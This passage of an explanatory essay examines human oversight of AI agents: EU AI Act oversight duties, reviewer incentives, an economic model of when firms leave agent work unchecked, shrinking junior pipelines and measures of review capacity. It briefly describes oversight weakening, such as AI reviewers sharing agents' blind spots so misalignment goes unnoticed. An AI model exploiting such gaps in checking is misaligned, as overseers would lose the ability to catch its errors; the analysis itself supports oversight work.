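*Article 14* of the Act requires these systems to allow for human oversight. The people who oversee them must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

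These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the duties without fixing the Act's excessive demands on these systems.

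The duties focus more on whether overseers can check the system's work than on whether they have a reason to. A company could appoint a trained person with full authority to stop the system, then judge them by how many cases they clear in a day. The company might appear to comply, but the overseer would have a strong reason to approve cases quickly.

Regulators will also find it hard to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Regulators could base part of such a standard on what share of realistic planted errors overseers catch during normal work and how many correct results they reject. This would tell regulators more than a training certificate does.

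For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second person can catch errors the first one misses, but each may also rely on the other. Suppose both are paid a bonus only when the final result is correct, and each check costs the person doing it $2 and catches 80% of errors. If the checks are independent, the second catches only another 16% of errors. At a 1% error rate, someone checking alone would need a $250 bonus to make the check worthwhile, but each person would need $1,250 if the other was already checking. Rewarding each person for the deliberately planted errors they catch themselves avoids this problem, because neither can earn the reward through the other's work.

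## Does human checking become scarcer as agents improve?

Even a firm with good reason to check its agents' work needs people who can do it. If the need for checking grows faster than the supply of capable reviewers, each additional hour of their time becomes more valuable, and they have to skip checks that would once have been worth making.

### The argument that checking will be the bottleneck

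Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) In their model, agents get cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking depends on human time. In its simplest form,

cost of automating a task = difficulty / *K*,

cost of checking it = *w* × *t* / *S*,

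where *K* combines computing power and knowledge, *w* is the wage, *t* is how long the outcome takes to show whether the work was right, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. The delay *t* can be milliseconds for a program that won't compile or years for a venture-capital investment. It counts as a cost because the reviewer stays responsible until the outcome is known.

A firm uses an agent for a task when the agent costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the work when the check costs less than its checking budget. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person, minus the share that firms can afford to check. If these shares are 60% and 50%, the gap is ten percentage points. The two groups of tasks overlap only partly, so work falls into four zones: tasks in both groups, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither.

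| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents do it for less** | Safe industrial zone: 35% | Runaway risk zone: 25% |
| **People do it for less** | Human artisan zone: 15% | Pure tacit zone: 25% |

Fixing a bug that an existing test exposes belongs in the safe zone. Corporate strategy is closer to the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write a persuasive plan in minutes but the plan's flaws may take years to appear. With these invented shares, the runaway risk zone is much larger than the ten-point gap. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative even when some work is in that zone, so the zone's size is the better measure of danger.

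### Why a firm might use work it can't check

Suppose a person can do a market analysis well for $60, and an agent can do one for $1. Checking the agent's analysis properly costs $100. Using it unchecked causes $90 of damage on average, and the firm bears 20% of that.

| Option | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does it | $60 | $60 |
| An agent does it, with a check | $101 | $101 |
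| An agent does it, without a check | $19 | $91 |

The firm chooses the unchecked agent, although the person would cost less overall. It would choose the person only if it bore more than about two-thirds of the damage. When the agent cost $30, bearing a third of the damage would have been enough for the firm to choose the person. Cheaper agents therefore make unchecked work attractive even to firms that bear much of the damage.

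Catalini and colleagues derive a firm's best checking budget from a similar tradeoff. The budget grows with the firm's liability and the number of agents it runs, and shrinks as agents become better aligned, meaning they more reliably do what people intend. A firm that pays nothing for failures spends as little on checking as it can.

### What the model assumes

Some steps in this argument follow from the equations, while others are built into them.

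| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | Assumed |
| Agents can eventually do any task for less than a person | Derived |
| More computing power doesn't make human checking cheaper | Assumed |
| Agents' share of tasks outgrows the share people can check | Derived |
| People do less routine work as agents take it over | Assumed |
| Experience falls and checks cost more, unless people practise in other ways | Derived |
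| AI reviewers share agents' blind spots, so alignment worsens unnoticed | Assumed |
| Firms that don't pay for failures check too little | Derived |

Most of the argument depends on the assumption that computing power doesn't make human checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that help reviewers, but treat them as a separate investment that society has to choose to make. If the progress that improves agents also improved those tools, the gap might not widen at all.

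The checking formula is debatable too. It makes a check ten times as expensive when the outcome takes ten times as long to appear, but reading a plan takes about the same time whether its results arrive next month or in five years.

In one of the paper's extensions, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so more experienced reviewers cost more per check. Taken literally, this implies that checking would become cheaper if reviewers lost experience, which is the opposite of the main result. The paper only sketches its extensions and leaves the full analysis to a later version.

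### Where would new reviewers come from?

People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and agents tend to take over the routine tasks that beginners learn on. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". It differs from the loss of skill among existing supervisors, because here the next generation never acquires the skill. In the model,

yearly change in experience = practice on real work + simulated practice − *d* × experience,

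where *d* is the share of experience that wears away each year. In the long run, experience settles at total practice divided by *d*. If agents took over half the practice and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually halve. With *d* at 10%, half of that decline would take about seven years, so a shortage could be hard to see at first and slow to reverse.

If reviewers with half the experience found mistakes half as fast, *α* in the worked example would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The best length for a check of a customer email would rise from 10.4 minutes to 13.9, and the combined cost of time and remaining risk would rise from $15.40 to $23.86.

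Employers could replace some of the lost practice. Catalini and colleagues favour simulated cases, which they expect AI to improve. Reviewing might also be good training if juniors are then told what they missed, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did better after feedback. A junior who checks work with deliberately planted errors could see more kinds of mistake in a month than one who writes routine code, but it would take years to learn whether this produces experts.

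Experts also help to automate their own work. A lawyer who corrects an agent's draft contract creates an example that the next model can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a design team at Anthropic that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website. The team started using AI for this in the spring and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Automating their own work may lower experts' pay, but it eases a shortage of reviewers if the next model makes fewer of the mistakes they corrected.

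### Anthropic's junior hires

Anthropic's hiring fits the prediction that junior work will disappear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In an April 2026 survey reported by 华尔街见闻, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes co-founder Jack Clark, who says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

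These percentages are easy to misread because the company tripled in size in a year. If it hired 100 technical people in one period and 300 in the next, the share of juniors among them could fall from 27% to 9% while the number of juniors hired stayed at 27.

The number of juniors on Anthropic's technical staff probably rose. The Chinese news article *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of all employees. If the total number of employees tripled over the same period, the technical staff grew about 2.75-fold and the number of juniors about 1.8-fold. Anthropic may therefore be training more beginners than before, though fewer per experienced colleague.

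A company growing this fast has other reasons to prefer people who need little training, and it is prominent enough to attract them. It can also rely on other employers to train people, which wouldn't work if every employer did the same. The source is also not neutral. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

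Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found no effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. It did find a 14% relative decline in the hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into those occupations, but this was barely statistically significant. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment for the same age group, concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work rather than assisting with it. In July 2026 McCrory, who works for Anthropic, still saw no significant effect on the US labour market as a whole (Fortune, 2026). These figures all concern jobs, and a fall in junior jobs now would affect the supply of expert reviewers only years later.

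### Why people may need to check less

Each check becomes less valuable as agents improve. In the worked example, an agent must be far more reliable before people can stop checking its database changes than its emails. Reviewers should therefore be able to stop checking routine work first and concentrate on high-stakes work.

Exact tests and tools that show what a command would do can also make checking easier. Checking may also need less expertise than is assumed in the scarcity argument. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that people who know more about a field succeed more often with Claude, but that experts succeed only modestly more often than intermediate users. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent debugging also fell by nearly half.

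If intermediate users can supervise almost as well as experts, there are many more potential reviewers. But coding work counts as a "success" here if there is evidence such as passing tests or committed code, so some successes may have defects that only an expert would notice.

People can also leave the ordinary cases alone. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) shows that when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them, it makes sense for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to specialists. Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, said of his own job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

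If agents do the work and pass exceptions to a specialist who spends 12 minutes on each, the specialist can handle 40 in an eight-hour day. That supports 800 tasks a day if agents pass on 5% of them, and 4,000 if they pass on 1%.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends Garicano's model to AI agents. It assumes that computing power is abundant, so human time limits the work people and agents do together. Agents that know about as much as today's workers take over routine tasks and push people towards solving exceptions. Agents that know as much as today's specialists can solve exceptions too, and push some specialists back into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases because agents let them apply their expertise cheaply.

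This suggests that demand for people who handle exceptions could rise at first and then fall for all but the best of them. But this prediction assumes that everyone's knowledge can be ranked on one scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models a case where people and AI are each stronger in a different area, so together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. People could then remain useful for reviewing agents that know more than they do in most areas.

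A more serious difficulty is that an agent can pass on only the exceptions it recognises. In Garicano's model and its extension, someone who can't solve a problem can ask for help. But an agent that misjudges something often doesn't detect the mistake, as in the branch case. Suppose an agent gets 200 of 10,000 tasks wrong and passes on half of those. The specialist sees 100 mistakes, and the other 100 are hidden among 9,900 tasks that look finished. The study of hospital questions described earlier found that AI systems with similar accuracy differ a good deal in how well they identify their own wrong answers.

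### Ten times the work, a fifth of the share

Whether people spend more or less time checking depends on three quantities:

total review time = number of tasks × share reviewed × time per review.

Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks a month and people spend ten minutes on each of the 20% they review.

| | Tasks | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 20% | 10 | 33 |
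| Ten times the work, a fifth of the share | 10,000 | 4% | 10 | 67 |
| The same, with reviews twice as fast | 10,000 | 4% | 5 | 33 |
| The same, with reviews twice as slow | 10,000 | 4% | 20 | 133 |
| Ten times the work, a twentieth of the share | 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 17 |

If the amount of work grows tenfold and the share needing review falls to a fifth, the total time people spend on review doubles. To keep that time constant, the share would have to fall to a tenth, or each review would have to take half as long.

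Reviews could get slower as agents improve, because the cases left for people will tend to be the hard ones. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight of those tasks more valuable.

When agents make fewer mistakes, each piece of work needs less checking, but people also delegate more. For customer emails in the worked example, cutting the error rate to a quarter would shorten the best check from 10.4 minutes to 3.5, but a tenfold increase in volume would more than triple the total review time. If the error rate fell to an eighth of its original level, no email would be worth checking, however many the agent sent. Demand for checking a particular kind of work could therefore grow for years and then disappear.

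*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the number of code changes each Anthropic engineer submits has grown 5.1-fold since December 2025. To keep each engineer's review hours constant, people would have to spend about 80% less time on each change. People deleted or reversed agents' code as often as their own, which suggests that the company has managed this without an obvious loss of quality so far.

### What would separate the two views?

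People might review a smaller share of the work because they can't keep up or because the work no longer needs it, so a fall in that share would fit either view. Other measures would better distinguish between the two.

| Measure | If checking is becoming scarcer | If agents need less checking |
|---|---|---|
| Time that finished work waits for review | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Serious mistakes per 1,000 unreviewed tasks | Stays level or rises | Falls |
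| Time spent on cases of equal difficulty and risk | Falls | Stays level, unless tools improve |
| Pay for expert reviewers, relative to similar experts | Rises | Stays level or falls |

The late-2026 figures are only indirect evidence on these measures. Anthropic's agents spend much of their time waiting for people, but that includes waiting for instructions and answers as well as reviews. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and that the increase is 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This suggests that coordination takes more of people's time, although the company's growth accounts for part of the increase.

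Evidence on pay is weaker still. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, which could reflect either a shortage of good reviewers or a demand for experienced people because each can produce more with agents. Comparing the pay of experts who mainly check agents' work with that of equally experienced people who mainly direct it would help separate these explanations. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that the best reviewers may move to a few firms that accept liability for agents' mistakes, so hiring by insurers and auditors could be an early sign of this shift.

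Software teams could measure review queues now, because their systems usually record when someone submits a change, when a reviewer approves it and whether anyone later reverses it. If teams published these times for changes of similar size and risk, along with the rate of serious mistakes in unreviewed work, we could tell whether people are skipping checks because they no longer need them or because they lack the time.
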